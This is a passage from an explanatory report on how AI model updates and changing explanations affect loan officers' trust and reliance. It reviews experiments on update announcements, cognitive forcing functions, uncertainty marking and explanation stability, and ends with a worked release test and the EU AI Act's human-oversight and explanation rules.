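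However, the update did not reliably affect how often people's final predictions matched the model's, in any of the experiments. So an officer might tell the bank that she trusts the updated system less but still accept as many of its predictions as before.

Wang and Yin argue that their experiment probably shows the largest effects to expect, because the reasons changed so conspicuously. If adoption didn't change there, it is unlikely to change after a subtler update. The size of the change makes this argument plausible, but other parts of the design made an effect harder to detect. Participants could earn a bonus of at most $1.20, so they had little reason to reconsider each prediction. The researchers also measured adoption by the agreement rate, which correlated with the switch rate at between 0.63 and 0.69. The two measures therefore share less than half of their variation, so a small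 effect on switching could have gone unnoticed.

People's trust changed even though all the new models were equally accurate on the cases they saw. The change may have been reasonable, because a model that relies on the month of a loan could do badly on other cases. But participants had no evidence about other cases, and they would presumably have reacted the same way to sensible reasons that didn't reflect how the model made its decisions.

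### The belief that newer is better

Wang and Yin also looked for the reasons behind these reactions using path analysis, which estimates how one variable affects another through intermediate variables by linking several regressions. In all the experiments, people who perceived more change in the model's reasons also thought the new model was more accurate, and people who thought it was more accurate reported more trust. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume updates are improvements and take a bigger change as a sign of a bigger improvement.

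This belief could mislead the bank's officers. In the mushroom experiment, the researchers changed the model's reasons by retraining it on skewed samples. They trained one new model mostly on mushrooms with smooth caps, so the cap's surface seldom appeared among its reasons. Anyone who took that change for an improvement would have been crediting the model for having less varied training data.

But the evidence that people hold this belief is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the new reasons, but they could only measure how much change people perceived and how accurate people thought the new model was. They did this at the end by asking whether people agreed that the new model "utilizes very different features" and that it "seems to be more accurate". Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and that alone would produce a correlation between the two answers.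 The path analyses also included only people who had understood the old model, between 98 and 120 per analysis.

The mushroom results raise another doubt. People who saw completely new reasons didn't end up trusting the model more, though they should have if greater change made the model seem more accurate and that raised trust. Wang and Yin suggest that another effect may have cancelled this one out. For example, people may also have disliked losing their picture of how the model worked. But the experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

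The bank could test the belief by giving two groups of officers the same new model and the same new reasons. It would tell one group that the update was meant to improve accuracy, and the other that it was meant to cut running costs. If the first group rates the model as more accurate than the second group does, the officers' beliefs about the update must be the cause.

People also seem to have judged good and bad changes by different standards. They thought the model had become less accurate when its reasons for loan predictions became less sensible, but more sensible reasons hardly affected how accurate they thought it was (*r* = 0.135). Wang and Yin speculate that people expected the update to produce sensible reasons, so they gave no extra credit when it did but were shocked when it didn't.

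### When a prediction is a surprise

An expectation violation occurs when a system behaves differently from how someone expected. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied how these violations affect trust. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and scores from an AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

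People trusted the system less when its scores were inaccurate, and their own ratings differed more from those scores. In the researchers' analysis, surprise accounted for all of inaccuracy's effect on trust and part of its effect on ratings. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had hoped that explanations would make those scores more surprising. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

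The role of surprise is less certain than the effect of explanations. The researchers planned to test whether inaccurate scores made the system seem less competent and so lowered trust. They made surprise the central link only while writing the paper. Because they measured surprise instead of controlling it, people may have called a score surprising because they already distrusted it.

If the result holds for loans, a plausible reason could stop an officer from acting on her surprise at a prediction, even when that surprise is useful. Suppose the updated model predicts that an applicant with a long record of repayments will default. The officer might reject the prediction if she saw it alone, but accept it after reading that the applicant's income is low for the size of the loan.

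A change in the reasons for a prediction can surprise people even when the prediction itself does not, but how informative their surprise is depends on how well founded their expectations were. A loan officer who has never thought about where applicants live will be surprised to see "state of address" on the list of reasons. The model may be at fault, or she may not have heard that house prices in that state have collapsed.

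### Updates that change where the model goes wrong

Wang and Yin kept the predictions the same to study the reasons separately. Real updates usually change some predictions as well, which can cause harm even when the new model is more accurate. Wang and Yin describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2019), who called an update incompatible if the new model makes mistakes on cases that the old one got right. After such an update, people made significantly worse decisions because they no longer knew when to rely on the model.

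For example, suppose 60 of 100 applicants are salaried and 40 are self-employed. An officer has learned that the old model is reliable only for salaried applicants. She accepts its predictions for them and judges the self-employed herself, getting 30 of the 40 right.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for salaried applicants | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Correct predictions for self-employed applicants | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
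| All correct predictions | 80 | 92 |
| Officer's correct decisions if she keeps her old habit | 90 | 84 |

The new model makes 12 fewer mistakes, but the officer makes 6 more. If she accepted all of its predictions, she would get 92 right, but she can't know that until enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

One way to measure compatibility is the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. If the new model is still right about the 20 self-employed applicants that the old one got right, the share is 74 out of 80, or about 93%. The bank can calculate this from old files before it installs the update, and should do so separately for each kind of applicant. Here, all six new mistakes are about salaried applicants, whose files the officer has stopped checking.

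A change in the reasons given for salaried applicants might be a sign that the model now makes mistakes on different applicants. The sign is unreliable, because the reasons can change while the predictions stay the same, as they did in Wang and Yin's experiments. The change should make the officer less sure of what she has learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses. This doubt is different from trusting the model more or less overall, a difference she could easily miss if she assumes that every update is an improvement.

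### Announcing an update to win back trust

Sometimes the bank will update a model because its officers have lost faith in it. Researchers use the term "trust repair" for attempts to restore trust after a failure. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared several ways of doing this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They had 300 people classify pictures with the help of a simulated AI system, half of them shapes and half animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a triangle or a horse, and others were invented shapes or animals that few people would recognise.

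The AI was right about 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four-fifths of the participants read a message in which the AI either apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The rest read no message.

After the AI got most of ten pictures wrong, average trust in it on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The AI then did equally well for everyone, but people who had read about an update ended up trusting it about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing, a difference about as large as the earlier drop.

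The other messages were less effective. A promise worked no better than silence, and a denial worked worst. Pareek and colleagues consider apologies effective too, but judging by their figures, an apology beat silence by only about 0.3 points in each task, and either difference could be due to chance. All the messages acknowledged that trust had fallen and expressed hope of regaining it, yet the promise made little difference, so the news of an update was probably what mattered.

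Some participants gave the reason that Wang and Yin could only infer. One wrote, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." The AI was more accurate than it had been during the bad run, but the update was fictional and the message contained no evidence of improvement. People who read the message ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although it was no more accurate than it had been then.

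The experiment could not show whether announcing an update makes people slower to notice that an AI has not improved, because no participants read about an update and then worked with an AI that was still wrong most of the time. The researchers also measured only how the messages affected stated trust, so it is unclear whether people became more willing to accept the AI's answers. Wang and Yin's results are a reason not to assume that they did.

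People used the AI's answers about pictures they could judge to decide whether to trust it about pictures they couldn't. The odds that they would agree with the AI about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. An officer might similarly test an updated model on applicants whose prospects seem obvious. Pareek and colleagues point out that this works only if the AI is about as accurate on the hard cases as on the easy ones.

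### Recovery without an announcement

Trust can also recover simply because the system starts working again. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 people looked for weapons and tools in X-ray images of baggage with an AI's help. The AI was right about the first 12 images, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. People's agreement with the AI fell sharply during the three errors, then returned to about its earlier level. At the end, they reported more trust than before they started.

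This recovery was reasonable, because the AI was right about 36 of the 39 images and people could often see that for themselves. In a pilot study, people working without the AI got 91.3% of cases right. A loan officer can't see for herself whether her model is accurate again after a bad month, so her trust may recover more slowly or for worse reasons.

The type of explanation affected how people reacted to the errors. Some people saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer, while others saw similar objects from the AI's training data. While the AI was making errors, people who saw similar objects agreed with it more often and made more wrong decisions than those who saw saliency maps. The similar objects always came from the category the AI had chosen, so they tended to support its answer even when it was wrong. A bank's system that explained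 predictions with similar past borrowers might likewise keep officers' trust up after a bad update.

Some participants saw an explanation only if they asked for it, and they asked less often after the errors. If loan officers react like this, they may have stopped reading a faulty model's explanations by the time the bank repairs it, so they won't learn that the reasons have improved.

These participants also reported more trust at the end than people who saw an explanation for every image. But Wang and colleagues found no difference in how often the groups agreed with the AI. In the loan experiments, stated trust also changed without a change in behaviour.

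### A model of trust that changes with experience

A formal model can show why trust might change without much effect on behaviour. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat trust as a hidden state that changes from case to case and affects whether a person accepts the AI's advice. Their model has three parts:

$$P(z_1 \mid x_1, o), \qquad P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_t, e_{t-1}), \qquad P(\text{accept}_t \mid z_t, x_t, e_{t-1})$$

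Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the person's level of trust on case *t*. The first part gives her initial trust, which depends on her background *o* and the first case *x*<sub>1</sub>. The second gives the probability of moving from one level of trust to another, which depends on the current case and on *e*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, the feedback from the last one. She learns from this feedback whether the AI was right and whether she was right to accept or reject its advice. The third part gives the probability that she accepts the AI's advice at each level of trust. This is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes step by step and has to be inferred from behaviour.

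Suppose, to simplify, that an officer's trust can only be high or low. She accepts 90% of predictions when it is high and 50% when it is low. If there is a 70% chance that her trust is high, she will accept the next prediction with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

Now suppose she accepts a prediction that turns out to be wrong. After an error like this, high trust becomes low 40% of the time, and low trust becomes high 5% of the time. The chance that her trust is high falls by 26 percentage points, to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 44%. Her chance of accepting the next prediction falls by only about 11 points, to 67%.

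With these invented figures, every ten-point change in the probability of high trust changes acceptance by only four points, because even an officer with low trust accepts half the predictions. Something like this may explain why Wang and Yin found an effect on stated trust but not on adoption.

Li and colleagues tested their model on 245 people who guessed whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 20 guesses with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the answer after each guess. The version with three levels of trust fitted best. It predicted people's choices more accurately than several standard machine-learning methods and a rival model. The rival model assumed that people estimate the AI's accuracy from its record, giving more weight to recent cases, and then weigh benefits against drawbacks.

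The researchers inferred trust from what people did, so "trust" is their name for whatever hidden state best predicted that behavior, and it might partly reflect attention or mood. Everyone in their study earned ten points for a right answer, but some lost five points for a wrong one and others lost 20. Trust was more stable among those with more to lose. If the same is true at work, bank officers who handle large loans may react less to an update, good or bad, than Wang and Yin's participants did.

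The bank could study its updates the same way by adding to the model whether the system had just changed and how much its reasons had changed. The bank could then estimate how often officers' trust rises or falls after an update. However, Li and colleagues' participants got feedback after every case. Loan officers rarely get any, so the bank would need many more decisions to estimate the same probabilities.

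### Right and wrong reactions to a change

Whether an officer reacts well depends on how the system changed. A change is an improvement if the new model is more accurate for current borrowers or its explanations are more faithful, and a decline if the model is less accurate or its explanations are less faithful. Accuracy and faithfulness can move in opposite directions, and the officer's trust in the predictions and trust in the reasons should then do the same. Each of the four simpler cases below could occur at the bank.

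| The change | The officer's trust | Example | Bias that could explain a wrong reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the better | Rises | The new model gives missed payments their proper weight, and recent repayments show that it makes fewer mistakes | – |
| For the better | Falls | House prices collapse in one state, and the retrained model rightly lists "state of address" | Confirmation bias, if she rejects the reason because it contradicts her beliefs, or anchoring on the old reasons |
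| For the worse | Rises | A less accurate model comes with a new text generator that writes more sensible reasons | The belief that newer is better, or confirmation bias |
| For the worse | Falls | A faulty data feed makes the model rely on the month of the application | – |

Wang and Yin recognise the danger in the second row, which is that people may trust a model less because an update reveals a real pattern they didn't know about. In their loan experiment, participants made no allowance for this possibility when the new model's reasons stopped making sense to them.

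To find out which bias explains the second row, the bank could show the new model to officers who have never seen the old one. If they also reject "state of address", their existing beliefs about borrowers are probably the cause. If only officers who have used the old model reject it, they are probably anchored on the old reasons. For the third row, the bank could describe the same system to two groups of officers and tell only one group that it has been updated. If that group trusts it more, the belief that newer is better is probably part of the cause.

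An officer can also react correctly for a bad reason. If she trusts every update more, she will be right whenever the update is good, so the bank will learn nothing about her judgement from her reactions to good ones. The bank should test officers on old files with two new models, one more accurate than the old one and one less. For each model, some officers should see sensible reasons and others odd ones. If acceptance rises equally for both models, the officers can't tell a good update from a bad one. If it rises only when the reasons are sensible, they are judging the update by its explanations.

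Some officers will not react at all. They may have missed the change, or noticed it and rightly decided that it doesn't matter. The bank can find out which by asking them afterwards what reasons the system usually gives.

The bank should run part of this test without announcing the update. All of Wang and Yin's participants knew that the model had changed, and many still didn't notice new reasons. Officers who aren't told will probably notice even less. Those who do notice won't know about the update, so they can't assume that the new reasons are an improvement. They may suspect a fault instead, but none of these experiments tested that.

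## Presenting explanations and their changes

The bank decides when the prediction appears on an officer's screen, what appears with it, and what to tell her when either changes. Each choice can reduce one kind of error and increase another. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Error it mainly reduces | Error it may increase | Cost to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides before she sees the prediction | Overreliance | Underreliance if she defends her first answer, though in some tests overreliance rose | An extra decision on every file, and some irritation |
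| Errors become cheaper to find | Overreliance, if the file reveals the error | Overreliance on whatever she can't check | Small, once the bank has built the links |
| Explanations appear only when her trust is low | Underreliance | Overreliance, if the advice is wrong | A trust rating after every file |
| The explanation marks uncertain content | Overreliance on the marked parts | Overreliance on the unmarked parts | A little more to read |
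| The explanation gives both sides | Overreliance | Underreliance on a model that is usually right | Perhaps twice as much to read |

### Asking for the officer's judgement first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

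*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. The designs also most helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. If a bank adopts one, the officers who don't enjoy such thinking may therefore benefit least, even though they need the most help.

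Later tests of forcing functions have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, having people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation did make it worse.

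Asking officers for a first decision on every file would double the number of decisions they make, so the bank could ask for one on a random tenth of files instead. It would still learn how often officers change their minds and in which direction.

### Making errors cheaper to find

Explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in five studies with 731 people, whose results *AI Watchdog* summarises. The finding makes sense if people weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain from it. On that view, an officer should check a prediction when

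$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *q* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong prediction, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *q* is 20% and *L* is £5,000. The check is worth £100 to the bank, far more than 15 minutes of the officer's time costs. But the officer doesn't lose the £5,000 herself, and she has forty files to get through. If the bank links each reason to the line in the file that supports it, the same check may take her one minute, and she is more likely to make it.

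Links can't fully meet Fok and Weld's condition that people be able to verify the answer. If an applicant defaults because of an illness next year, *q* is zero today, so even a check that takes no effort is useless. The officer may also check the easy parts, find them accurate, and trust the rest too much.

A loan officer might learn more from an explanation she can edit. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that made people better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis by splitting it into steps and assumptions they could change. A similar tool for loans could show the affordability calculation and let the officer edit the applicant's income and debts. If she knows the applicant has a new job, she could enter the new salary and see whether the prediction changes.

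### Showing explanations only when trust is too low

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, proposed that an AI system adjust its explanations to the user's current level of trust. When trust is low, it adds reasons for its answer. When trust is high, it adds reasons why the answer might be wrong, or makes the user wait ten seconds.

All the results on reliance come from human participants. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with 20 to 30 people in each condition. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated in every experiment but the last.

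Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three versions of the task, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.25 in Spillner and colleagues' data, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the switch rates at each level of trust before they calculated the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

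Supporting explanations reduced underreliance when they were shown only when trust was rated 4 or below. Showing them all the time was less effective and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Counter-explanations and forced pauses reduced overreliance when they were used only when trust was rated above 8. Showing distrustful people the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds didn't help, and the message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning.

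The last experiment used a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, and showed the same pattern. In moments of low or high trust, the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Equivalently, the gap between how often people switched to correct advice and how often they switched to incorrect advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People therefore became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more or less willing to follow advice.

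This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most interventions, but the comparison is not fully random. Although participants were randomly assigned to groups, a participant's trust on question 20 depends on what she saw on the first 19, including any explanations. The low-trust moments in one group may therefore differ from those in the other.

The method would also be hard to use at a bank. Participants learned the right answer every time, which loan officers don't. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, so the bank would have to ask officers to rate their trust after each file. It should also tell them how it uses the ratings, because a system that changes its arguments according to how much the officer trusts it could easily become manipulative.

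### Marking what is uncertain

If part of a written explanation may be wrong, the bank can mark it, remove it or make it vaguer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these options in a study of 148 IBM employees, who read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether statements about each person were correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page.

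| What people saw | Judged correctly | Opened the source | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People who saw incorrect facts highlighted judged significantly worse than people who saw them removed or made vague. They also opened the source least often, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps some read the orange highlighting as emphasis.

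Do and Geyer suggest hiding doubtful content to build trust. But human reviewers had labelled every fact, so their system hid exactly the right ones. A bank's software would have to estimate which facts were doubtful, and would sometimes hide a true one. If it removed a missed payment from an explanation because the date was uncertain, it would create an omission, the kind of error that Park and colleagues' participants caught least often. Vague wording is safer for the bank, because an officer who reads "she may have missed a payment this spring" knows what to look for.

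A general warning might also prompt people to check. Do and Geyer cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study with six people by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports that such a phrase raised the share of answers whose source people opened from 30% to 70%. But its tables together imply that people who didn't open the source accepted about 99% of answers with an irrelevant source and 62% of answers with a relevant one, which is hard to believe because they couldn't have known which sources were relevant.

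### Arguing both sides

Two-sided explanations looked best in the exam study, though the data were insufficient to show that they improved discrimination more than reasoning traces did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a more radical version, Miller's "Evaluative AI", which drops the recommendation. The system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome and leaves the choice to the user. The officer would read the evidence pointing to repayment and the evidence pointing to default.

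Counterarguments can become less effective when people see them with every prediction. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw a counter-explanation than when they never saw one. If the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants, an officer who reads an argument against every prediction will mostly read bad arguments, and may learn to skip them. The bank could show two-sided explanations only for the applications where the model's confidence is lowest.

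### Telling officers what changed

A bank could update its AI model without telling the people who use it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice such changes. In the study, 252 people used a face-recognition model to match portraits from the American Civil War. The model switched at random between an older and a newer version, and after each round people said whether it was the same as in the previous round. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

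Participants said the model was different after 57% of real changes, but also in 62% of cases where nothing had changed. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at noticing change than continuity. A simpler reading is that they readily said "different" in both cases, because a *d′* of about −0.1 means they couldn't tell a changed model from an unchanged one.

Participants still did slightly better with the newer model, finding 62.6% of the true matches compared with 56.1% with the old one, without making more false matches. A silent update can therefore help people who haven't built habits around the old model. But the bank's officers have built such habits, and experiments by Bansal and colleagues, including those in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), show that even a more accurate update can make joint decisions worse for people who have.

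A plain announcement warns officers that their habits may be out of date, but it can also create unwarranted trust in the new model, as it did in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. A list of changes would give officers something to act on. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, proposes "update cards" that report how a model's accuracy, training data and known limitations have changed. He acknowledges that a card describes the model in general, so an officer may not know whether a change affects the file in front of her. Someone would also have to write a card for each update, and officers would have to read it.

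Rules could make the list more specific. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, a method that looks for simple rules describing where two models disagree. For the bank, a rule might be "self-employed, with a loan larger than a year's income", which an officer can apply to a file in seconds. The paper's experiments measured how well the rules captured the differences between models on various data sets.

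The bank could also give the reason for a change. Hatherley calls for "bi-factual" explanations, which explain why the new version predicts default for one applicant when the old version predicted repayment for a similar one. Ordinary counterfactual explanations can't do this, because they describe only the current model. But a bi-factual explanation would still be an approximation, and might give a plausible account of the update rather than its actual cause. Officers may be satisfied with "We changed the model because the data changed" if they respond to explanations of updates as people did to Eiband and colleagues' empty explanations.

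Of these options, researchers have tested plain announcements on people, while Hatherley proposes update cards and bi-factual explanations but does not test them. The bank could test three groups of officers on the same update, giving one group an announcement, one a list, and one a list with reasons, and compare how well each group tells the new model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

Another option is to keep the old model available during transitions, which *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) recommends based on a study of Reddit discussions about new chatbot releases. Reddit posts can show what annoys people about a release, but not whether they make better decisions with both versions. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten users of a photo-identification site who could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. The users developed conflicting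 theories about how the models differed, so officers would probably still need the notice.

### Keeping explanations stable

The bank could try to prevent unnecessary changes instead of explaining each one. Officers' understanding of the model would then remain usable, and applicants would benefit too. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it would lend to her if her income were £45,000. She takes a second job and reaches that income a year later, but the retrained model refuses her again.

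Black, Fredrikson and Wang (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, found that small differences in training often invalidate such advice. Setting a higher target, say £50,000, didn't reliably prevent this. They propose choosing a target where the model is confident and its output changes little with small changes to the inputs. This makes the advice last longer without changing the model.

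Other methods change how the bank trains the model. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) recommends a stronger penalty on large weights and smoother activation functions, which determine how each unit in a neural network responds to its input. On the data sets in the study, these choices made explanations more stable after retraining, with little loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues add a training objective that makes updates more compatible with the old model, and they also tested it on data sets. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked 20 experts in learning science when inconsistency in explanations becomes obtrusive.

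Forced stability is dangerous when the world really has changed. A bank could force it by training the new model to minimise

$$\text{error on recent loans} + \lambda \times \text{change in reasons since the last version}$$

With λ at zero, the model's reasons can change freely, while a large λ keeps them the same even if they no longer predict default well. If house prices collapse in one state, a model with a large λ may still give no weight to where applicants live, and the bank will make loans that a model with a smaller λ would have refused. Stabilising only the text of the explanation is worse, because it would hide that the model's reasons had already changed.

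*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a stability score based on the average change in an explanation's feature weights between successive versions of a model. A score near 1 means the weights hardly changed, but it doesn't show whether they should have.

The bank can test whether keeping the reasons stable makes the model less accurate by training it with and without the constraint. If both versions are equally accurate on recent loans, the change in reasons was probably arbitrary and preventing it does no harm. If the constrained version is less accurate, the constraint is keeping the model from learning a real pattern in the data.

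### One release from start to finish

Suppose the bank has retrained its loan model on recent repayments and wants to release it. All the figures in this example are invented.

Before anyone sees a result, the bank writes down what would stop the release. It will compare officers who use the new model with officers who keep the old one. It will stop the release if the new model's users have a *d′* at least 0.3 lower, or if they accept at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong predictions. It will also stop the release if a new reason turns out to be a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

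The bank then runs both models on 1,000 recent files with known outcomes that neither model was trained on. The old model is right on 800 and the new one on 830. The new model corrects 60 of the old model's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, so it keeps 770 of the 800 correct predictions, or about 96%. The two models' top two reasons have an average feature agreement of 0.55, compared with 0.9 when the bank reruns the explanation method on either model. "State of address" is now among the top two reasons on 38% of files, up from 4%.

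To find the cause, the bank retrains the model five times on the old data and five times on the new. Agreement is 0.85 among the models trained on the old data but 0.55 between those models and the ones trained on the new data, which suggests that the change comes from the data rather than from chance variation in training. Defaults have risen in two states where house prices fell. Of the 30 new mistakes, 22 are predictions of default for applicants in those states who repaid. The bank also trains a version to keep the old reasons, but rejects it because it gets only 805 files right. The lawyers check what else the state of address might be a proxy for and approve its use.

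The bank drafts a notice: "We have retrained the loan model on recent repayments. It was right on 83% of 1,000 past files, up from 80%. Its explanations now often list 'state of address' because defaults have risen in two states where house prices fell."

In the test, 40 officers each judge 40 files with the old model. Half of them then receive the notice and the new model, the others keep the old model, and everyone judges 40 more files. The bank uses only files on which both models make the same prediction, so the groups differ only in whether they receive the notice and which reasons they see. The predictions are wrong for half of the files.

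| Officers | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Old model, after | 82% | 50% | 0.92 | −0.46 |
| New model, first notice | 88% | 68% | 0.71 | −0.82 |
| Old model, retest | 81% | 51% | 0.85 | −0.45 |
| New model, second notice | 84% | 53% | 0.92 | −0.53 |

With the first notice, *d′* is 0.21 lower than with the old model, which is within the limit. But officers accept 18 percentage points more of the wrong predictions, so the release stops. Officers read that the model had improved and became readier to accept whatever it predicted, as the criterion shows. They also accepted 74% of the new mistakes, which the bank had shown them separately.

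The bank rewrites the notice, adding: "In those two states, it wrongly predicted default for 22 applicants whom the old model judged correctly. Check these files yourself before you refuse anyone." It repeats the test with forty other officers and different files. This time, the officers' acceptance rate for wrong predictions is only 2 percentage points higher than that of officers using the old model, and they accept 49% of the new mistakes. The bank releases the model with the second notice.

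Each group judged 400 wrong predictions in each round, so the difference between groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points if every decision is independent. Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, so the true standard error might be 7 points. In that case, a harmless release would fail the 10-point limit about 8% of the time, and a release that raised acceptance by exactly 10 points would pass about half the time. A smaller bank would have to pool several tests or accept more false alarms.

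### What the EU AI Act requires

If the bank lends to people in the European Union, it also has duties under the EU's AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for such systems.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and decide not to use it. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Awareness is a modest standard, because a warning on the officer's screen might help to meet it even if she went on accepting as many wrong predictions as before.

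Article 14 is in Chapter III, Section 2. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, that part of the Act will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. A separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

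Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the bank for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

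The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended *Article 113* makes the Act apply generally from 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't include Article 86. It therefore seems to apply already, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant and the bank that refused her could reasonably disagree about whether she can use the right before then.

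The bank should store the model version, the prediction and the explanation when it makes each decision. If it waits until an applicant asks for an explanation and then generates one from the current model, it may give her reasons that played no part in its decision to refuse her.
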